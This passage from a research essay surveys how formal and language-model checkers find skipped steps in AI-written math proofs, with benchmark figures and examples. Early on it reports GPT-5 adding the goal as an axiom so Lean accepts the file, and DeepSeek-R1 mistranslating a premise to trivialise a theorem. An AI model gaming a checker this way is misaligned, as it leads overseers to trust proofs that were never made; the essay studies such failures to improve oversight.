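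The researchers then divided the work into two stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the conclusion, with `sorry` as a placeholder for the proof. In the second, they gave it this file and the original problem and told it to write the proof without changing anything else. Over three runs of every problem, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. It tended to do this after its first attempts at a proof had failed. The share of definite answers that were correct fell to between 70% and 91%, depending on the model and the problem set.

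DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the file in the second stage. Its errors came earlier, when it translated the premises. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last Summer Olympics. The problem omits a fact the argument needs, one connecting Tokyo with the last Summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last Summer Olympics, so the conclusion followed immediately. Its reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial, but the model that judged the translations did not detect the change.

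GPT-5 translated the same premise accurately, couldn't derive the conclusion from it, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then reported that the answer was uncertain, but a checker that looked only at whether Lean accepted the file would have recorded a successful proof.

The added axiom was at least easy to detect, because a program can compare the two files. Whether it counts as a mistake depends on what the file is for. Gui and colleagues accept a translation that assumes the unsupported claim, because the written proof assumes it too. Kim and colleagues treat this as an error, because the model is supposed to derive the claim from premises that don't include it. An overseer could accept an added assumption if the checker reported it as a gap, but not if the checker counted the step as proved.

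These were short logic puzzles, not mathematical proofs, and both models date from 2025. The second stage could also have rewritten the file, since it was only instructed not to. Pistis prevents such changes by blocking access, which is safer than an instruction.

### Which remedies keep the gap visible?

The remedies that these studies use or suggest work at different points in the process, and most of them do not catch Version A:

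| Remedy | What it prevents | What happens to Version A |
|---|---|---|
| Translate only the claims, with `sorry` for every proof | The formalizer inventing an argument | It gets a `sorry`, but so does Version C |
| Restrict each step's premises | The prover borrowing from other steps | `decide` still proves the claim |
| Use a separate prover and lock the translation | The prover changing claims or adding axioms | The claim is still proved, but the earlier file remains |
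| Reward the formalizer for keeping gaps | The formalizer filling gaps out of habit | It gets a `sorry` where Version C doesn't, if the training works |

Safe uses the first remedy, so its formalizer cannot fill a gap. But every theorem starts with `sorry` in place of a proof, whether or not the trace gave a reason for the step.

*Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) defines a language that keeps slightly more information. A proof translated into it generates a list of gaps, each consisting of a proof obligation and a method for proving it. A separate trusted program must close these gaps. If the language has a suitable method, the gap for Version A could record the residue check promised in the trace, but the trusted program would still do the check itself.

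Another option is to keep the written argument and give up Lean. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as small blocks in ordinary language, each with premises, a conclusion and the argument connecting them. They instruct the model to add nothing and not to cover up gaps. An optional repair loop compares the blocks with the original and corrects differences.

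A language model then judges whether the argument in each block establishes its conclusion. This is closer to what an overseer wants to know than whether the conclusion can be proved at all. In one solution to a 2024 IMO problem, a lemma showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The translation preserved this leap, and the judge rejected the block. For Version A, the argument would contain only the words about checking residues, so a strict judge could object that the check is missing. But language model judges often accept solutions with a deleted computation.

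A checker could combine several of these methods by saving a translation of the written argument, locking it, and letting a prover work on a copy. For the claims about divisibility by 5 or 4, the two files should look like this:

| Version | Saved translation | After the prover has worked on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | `sorry` | Proved |
| B | `sorry` | Refuted |
| C | Proved from the five cases | Proved |

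The saved translation separates Version C from the other two, and the prover's copy separates the false claim in Version B from the true one in Version A. But this method depends on the first column, where the models in the deletion experiment did badly.

Gui and colleagues suggest prompts or training that explicitly reward a formalizer for preserving gaps and errors, but they haven't tested this. Rewarding every `sorry` would fail, because a model could earn the reward by leaving every proof empty. The reward would have to compare translations of two versions of a solution, one that gives the reason for a step and one that omits it. The formalizer would get credit only if it translated the reason in the first and left the claim unproved in the second. The researchers' data already contain suitable pairs, since each edited solution has an original.

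## Can a checker tell a skipped step from an acceptable omission?

Even if a formalizer marked every gap in Version A with a `sorry`, an overseer would want the checker to flag the missing residue check but not the factorization. The checker therefore needs a way to decide which gaps the intended reader could fill.

### Why mathematicians leave work out

Mathematicians omit steps mainly to communicate better. As Fallis argued in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (2003), a proof's new ideas are easier to see when it leaves out what readers can reconstruct from shared background knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fallis calls an inference "basic" if mathematicians accept it in a proof without further argument. A checker needs this standard, but a program can't compute it because it depends on what mathematicians accept.

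According to Hamami, an omission of this kind occurs when the step as written doesn't justify its conclusion, but the author knows and has verified a chain of accepted inferences that does, and readers can easily reconstruct that chain. A checker that measures how hard a gap is to fill can test only whether the chain is easy to reconstruct, not whether the author has verified it. Readers of human proofs mostly trust the author to have done so.

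Standards for what a proof may omit also change over time. Greek mathematicians accepted conclusions that Euclid took from a diagram, but modern mathematicians see those steps as gaps. Hamami argues that no definition based on formal derivation alone can explain this change, since whether a derivation exists doesn't depend on the century. It doesn't depend on the reader either, which makes it hard for a checker built on Lean to tell a skipped step from an acceptable omission.

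Interviews with mathematicians give some idea of how readers decide whether an omission is acceptable. Andersen's *Reading Mathematical Proofs as Narratives* compares reading a proof to reading a story. Readers of both use "scripts", expectations from experience about how such texts usually go, to fill in what the text leaves out. For instance, a proof by induction that 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² shows that the formula holds for n = 1 and that each case implies the next. An experienced reader recognizes the pattern and doesn't need an explanation of why this covers every n.

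In the interviews Andersen draws on, mathematicians said they read quickly through the parts of a proof that went as they expected and slowed down when something surprised them. One supervisor looked at the general pattern of a proof for "red flags". The interviews don't describe the mathematicians' expectations in any detail, so a programmer couldn't turn them into rules.

This way of reading works less well for model-written proofs. Checking residues is the standard way to prove that 5 divides something, so an experienced reader would probably pass over the sentence in Version A. But a model trained on thousands of such proofs can write that sentence whether or not it has checked the residues, so a reader who stops only at surprises will miss the skipped steps that sound most ordinary.

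Scripts also differ between readers, so whether an omission is acceptable can depend on the audience. *Mathematicians writing for mathematicians*, a case study of a PhD student and an experienced supervisor, found that the two revised their joint paper largely to suit its intended readers.

### How much longer is the formal proof?

A checker lacks a reader's experience, but it can measure how much a formal proof adds to the written one. Nicolaas de Bruijn, who created Automath, an early language for computer-checked proofs, noticed that careful mathematics grew by a factor of "something like 10 or 20" when formalized, and that the factor stayed the same from the beginning of a book to the end. Freek Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* defines the factor as the size of the formal text divided by the size of the original, with both files compressed so that long names and blank space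 don't distort the result.

If the factor were constant, measuring it for each step would be a promising way to find skipped steps. A step whose Lean version was 100 times as long as the original would be worth checking if the factor for the other steps in the trace was 10.

In practice, the factor varies a lot. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives 4 as typical and 10 as not unusual, but its own formal proof came out slightly smaller than the original paper. This is despite the fact that 53 of its 240 lines prove things the paper doesn't. The reasons it gives are an existing library that already covered the background and Isabelle's automatic proof search. (The comparison is a little generous, because the original paper also includes a literature review and a bibliography.)

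Machine-written proofs can be very long. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude took eleven days and about fourteen million lines of Lean to complete the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Much of that is probably background theory that a number theorist would cite in a few words. The length also depends on who formalizes the result. One of the two formalizations of the unit-distance proof is more than twice as long as the other.

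An AI system called AxiomProver wrote a Lean proof for *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), and mathematicians then turned it into a paper. They describe this as working out the ideas behind the Lean file and deciding which routine details they could safely omit. They had to judge this themselves because nothing in the Lean file marked those details as routine.

### Flagging a step by the effort it takes

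A more refined proposal is to measure the effort each step takes. As a prover fills the gaps in a copy of the saved translation, the checker records how many attempts or lines each gap took, or which theorems the prover used. It flags a step only if the effort exceeds some threshold. The simplest version fixes a prover and a budget and flags any step the prover can't prove within that budget, so a weaker prover makes the checker stricter.

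Versions A and C show why this might work. In Version C, the five cases are already among the available facts when the proof concludes that 5 divides n⁵ − n, so the prover only has to combine them. In Version A, the prover has to find the cases itself. A prover strong enough to combine the cases but too weak to find them would close the obligation in Version C and fail on the one in Version A.

The threshold also has to let ordinary omissions pass, and *ProofGap* is useful for testing this. Its 26,116 obligations come from published solutions to 3,015 exercises in Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis*, a collection widely used for teaching calculus and related subjects. Lean has verified a proof of every obligation, so the steps are sound, and a checker that flags one is probably raising a false alarm.

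### From a textbook solution to 26,116 obligations

The researchers call each obligation a "proof gap", meaning the distance between the facts available at some point and the next claim. They don't use the term to mean that the textbook made a mistake.

A language model first rewrites each solution in the relaxed formal language from the previous section. The result still looks like a written proof, with lines such as "Have P" or "It suffices to prove P", and it can record the method named in the solution, such as "differentiate both sides". Programs check the syntax, and a screening step looks for missing assumptions and conclusions that the original doesn't support.

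Another stage removes ambiguities. For example, |x| can mean the absolute value of a number or the size of a set, and a solution may never state that x ranges over all real numbers. This stage also splits compound claims, so a < b < c becomes the three claims a < b, b < c and a < c. Ordinary code does most of this work, and a language model chooses between possible meanings when the code can't decide.

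A program then goes through the solution, keeping track of the available facts Γ and the current goal G:

| Line in the solution | Obligation | What changes afterward |
|---|---|---|
| "Have P" | Γ ⊢ P | P joins the available facts |
| "It suffices to prove P" | Γ, P ⊢ G | P becomes the goal |
| "We prove that P", followed by a proof | Those of the inner proof | P joins the available facts |
| End of the proof | Γ ⊢ G | Nothing |

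Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol translates each obligation into Lean. Several language models compare the translation with the source, and a person settles any case that any of the models flags.

One exercise involves an even function, meaning that f(x) = f(−x) for every x. The solution differentiates both sides to get f′(x) = −f′(−x). The Lean obligation is:

```lean
theorem gap2 (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h1 : Differentiable ℝ f)
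    (h2 : ∀ x : ℝ, Function.Even f → f x = f (-x)) :
    ∀ x : ℝ, Function.Even f → deriv f x = -deriv f (-x) := by
  sorry
```

A calculus student would use the chain rule here without writing it down. The Lean theorem doesn't mention differentiating both sides. The benchmark stores the method separately, and the models in the experiments weren't shown it. The missing method matters because, on Hamami's preferred account, an inference consists of its premises, its conclusion and the operation that leads from one to the other. An obligation of the form Γ ⊢ P includes the premises and the conclusion but not the operation.

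An average solution produces 8.66 obligations (the median is 7), and each has about eight facts available to it.

### How many sound steps get flagged?

The most natural test for "routine" is whether one of Lean's standard tactics can close the step unaided. The researchers tried eight of them, including `simp`, `ring`, `linarith` and `aesop`, a general search tactic. Together they closed 2,925 obligations, and `aesop` did most of the work. Stronger provers did much better:

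| Prover | Obligations tried | Closed | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight standard tactics | 26,116 | 11.2% | 88.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, eight tries | 26,116 | 35.4% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, eight tries | 280 | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, eight tries | 280 | 87.9% | 12.1% |

A checker that used only tactics would flag almost nine in ten steps of a published textbook solution. Goedel, the best of the three small specialized provers, would still flag almost two thirds of the steps. Some steps may be too terse for some students, and the researchers didn't ask any students. But students have worked with these solutions for years, so most of the steps are probably acceptable.

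The 12.1% for the best general-purpose models looks tolerable until one considers a whole solution. If false alarms were independent, the chance that a sound solution with 8.66 obligations drew no flag would be

(1 − 0.121)^8.66 ≈ 0.33

Only about a third of sound solutions would pass without a false alarm, and the average sound solution would have about one. For 90% to pass without any, the false-alarm rate per step would have to fall to about 1.2%, a tenth of these models' rate.

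False alarms probably aren't independent. In exercises where Goedel could prove the whole theorem, it proved 75% of the individual obligations on average, and 29% in the others, which suggests that hard steps tend to occur in the same exercises. As with translation errors, this clustering would leave more solutions with no false alarms without changing the average number.

The 12.1% may also be slightly off. The researchers chose the 280 obligations to include equal numbers from seven topics and four ranges of proof length, so the mix isn't typical. All three specialized provers closed 4 to 6 percentage points more of this sample than of the full benchmark, so the general models might also do a little worse on the full set. But each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and a higher limit would surely let the models close more. None of these figures includes translation errors,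 because the researchers had already checked the Lean statements, but a checker working on a new trace would have those errors too.

### A stronger prover misses more

A better prover would reduce false alarms, but it would also close more of the gaps that an overseer wants to find.

One experiment in *ProofGap* gives a rough idea of whether a checker detects bad or missing steps, although the paper doesn't test this. For each of the 280 obligations, *ProofGap* also has the models prove the complete exercise from its original premises, without any of the intermediate steps. A checker would face the same task if a trace stated the result and skipped the entire argument, so an empty argument would pass for any exercise that the prover can do.

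| Prover and number of tries | Sound steps flagged | Empty arguments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, eight | 60.7% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K3, eight | 18.9% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, eight | 12.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, eight | 12.1% | 21.4% |

The three rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show the trade-off most clearly. Increasing the number of tries from one to eight cut the false alarm rate from 20.7% to 12.1% but raised the share of empty arguments that passed from 13.0% to 21.4%.

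The trade-off is weaker between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Goedel on both measures. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged the same share of sound steps, but Opus let through 39 empty arguments while GPT-5.6 Sol let through 60. Opus would make the better checker because it is worse at proving complete theorems.

An empty argument is the largest possible skip. Traces more often leave out a single claim or case, which a prover can fill in more easily, so ordinary skips probably pass much more often than the last column suggests. Someone could measure this with the same data by deleting one claim from a solution, removing it from the facts available to later steps, and recording how much harder the next obligation becomes to prove.

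Newer systems are more likely to miss skipped steps. *Maestro*, the system of coordinated provers that proved nearly every statement in PutnamBench, would raise very few false alarms on competition solutions. But it could probably also fill in the whole argument that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out of its Putnam solution, and so fail to flag the omission.

One response is to record the effort even when the prover succeeds. Proof length tracks difficulty for current models. GPT-5.6 Sol proved all 70 obligations whose reference proofs take one or two lines, but only 60% of those whose reference proofs take 16 lines or more. A checker could let a strong prover finish each step and flag only the steps with long proofs. That would remove the false alarms caused by a weak prover, but it assumes that steps with long Lean proofs are the ones readers would find hard to fill in.

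### What Lean finds easy

The example from the start of this section is enough to show the problem. In Version A, the trace omits two pieces of work. Here they are in Lean:

```lean
example (n : ℤ) :
    n ^ 5 - n = (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) * (n ^ 2 + 1) := by
  ring

example : ∀ n : ZMod 5, n ^ 5 - n = 0 := by
  decide
```

The factorization is an acceptable omission and the residue check is a skipped step, but each takes one tactic to prove. A threshold on proof length therefore can't flag the residue check without also flagging the factorization.

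The length also depends on how the formalizer phrases the claim. If the theorem is stated as "5 divides n⁵ − n for every integer n", `decide` no longer works, because it can't check every integer. None of the eight tactics in the *ProofGap* experiment is likely to close it either. A tactics-only checker would therefore flag Version A under one translation and pass it under an equivalent one.

Calculations are the clearest example of work that is easy for Lean and hard for people. The tactic `norm_num` can prove in one line that 10,007 is prime. The obvious method by hand is to divide by each of the 25 primes below 100. The graders of the Open Proof Corpus failed proofs that left out heavy algebra, which is what Lean's tactics do best. A threshold on prover effort would therefore most readily allow the omissions that those graders penalized most.

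### What Lean finds hard

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, the field that makes calculus rigorous. Half are undergraduate textbook exercises and half come from PhD qualifying exams. People wrote the Lean statements, and three other experts reviewed each one, so mistranslation shouldn't account for many of the failures.

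GPT-5.5 did best, but with eight tries it proved only 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the PhD-level ones. GLM-5.1, an open model, proved one undergraduate theorem with 32 tries and none of the others. But when GLM-5.1 wrote ordinary proofs instead, GPT-5.5 judged 90 of the 100 undergraduate proofs and 75 of the 100 PhD-level proofs fully correct.

| Model | Written proofs judged correct, undergraduate / PhD | Theorems proved in Lean within 32 tries, undergraduate / PhD |
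|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 / 75 | 1 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 / 66 | 7 / 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 / 42 | 1 / 0 |

The difference is far too large for lenient grading to explain, although GPT-5.5 may have been lenient, since language models often pass solutions with a missing computation. The ranking of the models also changes. GLM-5.1 wrote the most correct proofs in natural language, while DeepSeek did best in Lean.

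Most of the failures had little to do with the mathematics. The models often cited Mathlib theorems that don't exist, or used the wrong name for ones that do. They also left proofs unfinished, sometimes by writing `sorry` in place of the difficult part, as a model might write "clearly" in a trace. In other cases they confused two types of number that a student reading a proof in measure theory would hardly distinguish. Mathlib measures the size of a set with a number that can be infinite, but most integrals have ordinary real values, and Lean requires an explicit conversion between the two.

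A checker that treated this kind of effort as a sign of missing reasoning would flag steps in analysis just because Mathlib is awkward there. The models in this study wrote each proof in one go, without running Lean or searching its library. With access to both, they would have avoided many of the invented names. Later systems with that access do far better on advanced material, but they also fill larger gaps.

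### Setting the threshold by topic or reader

If these differences were stable, a designer could try to correct for them in advance by giving the checker a separate threshold for each topic. In *ProofGap*, ranking the seven topics by the share of obligations closed gave the same order for all three small provers. Goedel closed 44% of the obligations about functions, limits and continuity but only 20% of those about integrals that depend on a parameter.

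Failure rates by topic are less stable for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 5% of the obligations about functions and limits and 22.5% of those about parameter integrals, while Opus 4.8 failed on 12.5% and 17.5%. Each topic has only 40 obligations, so some of this variation is chance. Still, a designer would need to recalibrate the thresholds whenever the prover changed, and probably whenever Mathlib gained a useful theorem.

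A designer could also calibrate the threshold to the reader. For first-year students, the designer could collect solutions that their teachers consider complete, measure the prover's effort on every step, and set the threshold so that only the hardest 5% of steps exceed it. Doing the same with research papers would give a different threshold for specialists. These thresholds would be a working substitute for the precise meaning of "routinely" that Hamami couldn't find.

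A threshold set to flag 5% of acceptable steps would flag at least one step in about 36% of sound solutions of average length, if the flags were independent. The residue check in Version A would fall below any such threshold, because `decide` closes it at once. The proportion of flags that point to real skips would depend on how common skips are, which matters a great deal for a monitor that reads many traces.

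Another approach is to limit the prover to tools the reader knows. *ProofGap* does something close to this for other reasons. Besides the Lean version, its benchmark has its own small proof language with 18 commands, most of which correspond to a recognizable move in a written argument, such as splitting into cases, supplying an example or applying one of 514 listed facts and definitions. If a language like this had no command that checks every case automatically, a prover would have to treat the five remainders in Version A separately, which would take about as much effort as the pupil needs.

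But restricting the checker's tools brings back false alarms. The language's automatic solver proved 10.9% of the obligations, and an AI agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol raised the total to 29.6%. The remaining obligations all have Lean proofs, so a checker limited to this language would flag about 70% of the steps in sound solutions. The language might suit beginners' arithmetic better than Demidovich's exercises, but each audience would need its own set of tools.

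A simpler checker could ask a language model how confident it is that a step is routine and flag the step if confidence is low, but a fixed cutoff would be unreliable if the model is badly calibrated. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models fill gaps in chains of equations and state their confidence in the results. Many were badly calibrated, mostly through overconfidence. The study measured confidence in answers, not in whether a step is routine for a reader, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to be better calibrated when judging what is routine.

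A checker could also use the wording of the trace, which a measure of effort ignores. Version A mentions doing a check, but neither version mentions multiplying out the factors. A stricter rule could require any work mentioned as done to appear on the page, even if a prover could easily supply it. This would separate the residue check from the factorization, which no threshold on proof length can do. The method labels in *ProofGap* would be a natural place to record these mentions. However, the rule would also flag every textbook that uses "a direct calculation shows" in place of the calculation, so it would work better for overseeing a model that has been asked to write out its checks than for reading ordinary mathematical prose.

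## Do formal checkers find bad steps better than a language model reading the proof?

A language model can also read a trace and point out bad steps without translating it into Lean. Which approach works better depends on what is wrong with the step. A false step is an untrue claim, as in Version B. An unsupported step is a claim that doesn't follow from the facts it cites, even if it is true. An omitted step is work that the trace leaves out, like the residue check in Version A. Most published tests use false steps, so they provide little evidence about omitted ones.

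The comparisons below use precision (the share of a checker's flags that point to real faults) and recall (the share of real faults that the checker flags) where the figures allow it.

### Computer algebra and lighter logic

Some checkers use formal tools that are easier to write for than Lean. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) describes one called MATH-VF. DeepSeek-V3 first rewrites a solution in SimpleMath, a notation close to ordinary mathematical writing, and links each conclusion to the earlier statements it depends on, usually four or fewer. The same model then judges whether each conclusion follows, and can use SymPy, a computer algebra program, and Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints.

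Zhou and Zhang tested how often MATH-VF correctly judged whole solutions to MATH-500 problems, and compared it with the same model reading the solutions without tools:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Its own accuracy | Judged correctly by the plain reader | Judged correctly by MATH-VF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.6% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
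| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.3% | 89.3% | 94.3% |

If a solution counts as correct when its answer is right, a judge that accepted every solution would get the scores in the second column. The plain reader did no better than that on DeepSeek V3's solutions. MATH-VF made 28% to 59% fewer mistakes than the plain reader.

The paper also reports scores of 2.2% to 6.8% for a version that translated solutions into Coq. These can't be accuracies in the same sense, because a judge that rejected every solution would have been right on 10.5% to 20.7% of them. The scores probably count the correct solutions that Coq accepted.

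MATH-VF helped less in choosing among eight solutions to a problem, where it beat the plain reader by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked the first error, MATH-VF had an F1 score of 74.1, compared with 78.3 for a trained process reward model with 72 billion parameters. The F1 score combines finding errors with accepting correct solutions. The reward model did much better on school problems and slightly worse on one of the two olympiad-level sets. Zhou and Zhang don't report precision and recall separately.

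These are tests of false steps. MATH-VF deliberately allows gaps between premises and conclusion, so it should pass Version A.

The paper's worked example shows both the value and the limits of using tools. The problem defines

f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1

and the step claims that x² < y whenever f(x) < 0. The critic asks for a factorization, receives (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), and approves the step. But the last sign should be a minus, and the step is false. When x and y are both 0, f(x) is −2, yet x² is not less than y. SymPy is unlikely to have made this mistake. It may be a slip in the figure, or an error by one of the language models that operate the tools. Either way, a reader can find it in a minute because the critic's working is on the page.

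*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea outside mathematics, to rule puzzles, tax law and biomedical questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Z3 then tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, Claude looks for supporting premises in the question, the source document or common knowledge, and Z3 tests the step again. For example, to get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.

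A step that still fails gets one of three labels: contradiction, ungrounded (no adequate premises found) or untranslatable. The first two are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that the claim "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise about ages, but the claim is only unsupported, because a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15.

The list of added premises is VeriCoT's most useful feature for finding skipped steps, because it shows what a trace relied on but didn't state. When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for premises, the share of traces that passed fell from 15.2–45.2%, depending on the dataset, to 0.6–3.3%. In Version A, the system might add "n⁵ and n leave the same remainder on division by 5" as common knowledge. The step would pass, but an overseer could see from the list that the trace never argued for that premise.

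VeriCoT's published "precision" is the share of passing traces with the right final answer, not the share of its flags that are correct. On the rule puzzles, 94.1% of passing traces had the right answer, compared with about 61% of failing ones. On the biomedical questions, the figures were 84.3% and about 80%, so a failure there was weak evidence of a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues had no labels for individual steps, so nobody can calculate how many bad steps VeriCoT caught.

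### Formal labels for a model that reads prose

Another option is to use formal tools only in training. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, had small models write solutions to logic problems and school word problems directly in formal notation. Z3 or Isabelle then labeled each step as right or wrong. The dataset, FoVer-40K, has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. The researchers used it to train two small process reward models, which read ordinary solutions without translating them.

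Kamoi and colleagues measured success on ProcessBench by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound step scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Training raised AUROC from 67.4% to 77.3% for a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff for flagging a step, so it doesn't give precision or recall.

ProcessBench again tests mostly false steps, but the training method can also label unsupported steps as wrong. In one example, the given facts are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". A step that derives C from B and "A implies B" is labeled wrong because it doesn't use "B implies C", even though C follows from the given facts. A reward model might learn from such labels to detect a missing premise, but nobody has tested this separately.

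The training can also make a reward model too strict. One solution reached 4.2 < x < 5.444… and rounded the upper limit to 5.44. The only integer in the range is still 5, but training lowered the model's score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68. Isabelle and Z3 have no label for an acceptable approximation.

### Making a model write out each inference

A checker can be strict without formal tools. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), an AI agent divides a proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in full, rather than looking for errors directly. For every step, it lists the facts taken from the proof, the outside theorems used and the routine background, and it must prove or cite each outside theorem.

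Every step starts as "open". The agent marks it "verified" if the expanded argument is complete, or "flawed" if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. A second pass re-examines each supposed flaw. The agent accepts the proof only if it verifies every step, and gives up after five rounds without progress.

Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a project that poses problems from mathematicians' own research. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for an invalid proof, a checker had to identify a step that was actually wrong. The counts are averages over three runs, and the last two columns follow from them:

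| Checker | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.67 | 8.33 | 74% | 77% |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 8 | 7.33 | 69% | 80% |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 82% | 90% |
| Sun's agent | 10 | 8 | 77% | 100% |

Sun's agent was the only method to catch every invalid proof, but it tied with sentence-by-sentence reading at 18 correct verdicts. The agent caught one more invalid proof and wrongly rejected one more valid proof, a difference too small to show that writing out each inference helps. Most of the improvement seems to come from reading the proof in small pieces.

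The three valid proofs that the agent rejected all relied on unstated conventions. In one, the agent objected that a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal. The stated definition allows this, but specialists assume the diagonal has no zeros. The objection resembles a false alarm from Lean, though no formal language was involved.

An even simpler method did better. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", it correctly judged all 21 proofs. Sun suspects, plausibly, that Gemini had seen public discussion of the problems in training. But the result gives no reason to prefer writing out inferences to looking for errors.

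The invalid proofs contain serious errors or gaps, but Sun didn't delete any steps. The method might also fill in omissions. Given Version A, the agent would probably write out the five residues itself and mark the step "verified". Its rule against replacing the original argument wouldn't prevent this, because checking residues is the argument stated in the trace. An overseer would have to compare the agent's notes with the trace to see that the agent had added the cases.

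Barkallah and colleagues' method rewrites a proof as small blocks in ordinary language. To test it, they collected a larger set of expert labels, consisting of 24 errors that referees had found in 16 proofs from FirstProof's second round. A single run of the method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors at 77% precision. When the same model read the proofs without rewriting them, it found 54%, or about three fewer errors, at 76% precision.

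At least one of the 24 errors closely resembles a skipped step. The proof included the claim, made "without calculation or argument", that a transformation reverses a relation between two objects. Barkallah and colleagues don't report a separate score for errors of this type.

Another test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Even after eight runs with a smaller model, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Neither comparison included a formal checker.

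### Missing premises

Formal checkers most clearly outperform language models at finding unsupported steps in artificial logic problems. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated problems with rules and facts in everyday language. A language model translated each step of a solution into the notation of Prover9, an automatic prover, which tested whether the step followed from the premises it cited. The results matched human judgments on 98.8% of steps. The best language model judge matched them on 87.2%, even though it also had reference solutions.

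In one solution, a model drew a conclusion from two facts but didn't cite the rule that connects them. Prover9 rejected the step, while the language model judges accepted it, probably because they filled in the rule themselves. One judge also rejected a valid step that combined three premises at once.

The test was unusually favorable to formal checking. The problems began as Prover9 formulas, and the translator saw examples of matching formulas and sentences. Prover9 also had no library, so it couldn't recover an invented rule that the solution didn't cite. In Version A, by contrast, the missing part is arithmetic that Lean can do itself. Formal checking should therefore keep its advantage when a solution omits a premise specific to the problem, such as the price of a shirt, but not when it omits mathematical work.

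### The nearest test of omitted steps

Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *LeanTutor*, come closest to directly comparing the two methods on omitted steps. They wrote proofs of elementary facts about the natural numbers and made 146 faulty versions by deleting a step near the end. LeanTutor translates each sentence into one Lean tactic and stops at the first error.

One of the proofs shows by induction that a + b = b + a. Near the end, it remains to show that the number after a + d equals the number after d + a. The deleted sentence used the induction hypothesis, a + d = d + a, to make the two sides identical. The next sentence states that they are equal. LeanTutor translates this as `rfl`, which succeeds only if the two sides are equal by definition. Lean reports an error because `rfl` is too weak to prove the equality without the deleted step.

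The formalizer, GPT-4o-mini, handled only 30.1% of the faulty proofs correctly, even with a complete Lean solution to the same theorem in its prompt. A formalization counted as correct only if it translated everything before the gap accurately and then produced an error at the gap. Without the Lean solution, GPT-4o-mini handled 14.4% correctly.

Patel and colleagues then took 21 of the proofs that LeanTutor had handled correctly and compared its feedback with that of GPT-4o-mini working alone. Two graders, who didn't know which system had written which feedback, gave both systems an average of 3.4 out of 5 for identifying the error accurately. LeanTutor's hints and suggested next steps scored higher.

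This tie is discouraging for the formal approach, because the selection left out every proof that LeanTutor had translated badly and every deletion that Lean hadn't flagged. However, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model would translate such simple proofs much more accurately. The comparison also contained no sound proofs, so it doesn't measure how often either system raises false alarms.

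*Mind the Gap* (2025) trains a small language model to find and fill in missing steps without using a formal checker. The training data are complete solutions with steps removed. The paper shows that one can train a model for this task directly, but it doesn't compare the model with Lean.

No published study appears to have tested a formal checker and a language model on the same mathematical traces with steps deleted and reported precision and recall for both. Gui and colleagues tested formalizers on their own deletions, while *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* tested language model judges on different ones. The 321 edited solutions from Gui's team and the originals would be enough for a first comparison.

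### What each kind of verdict offers

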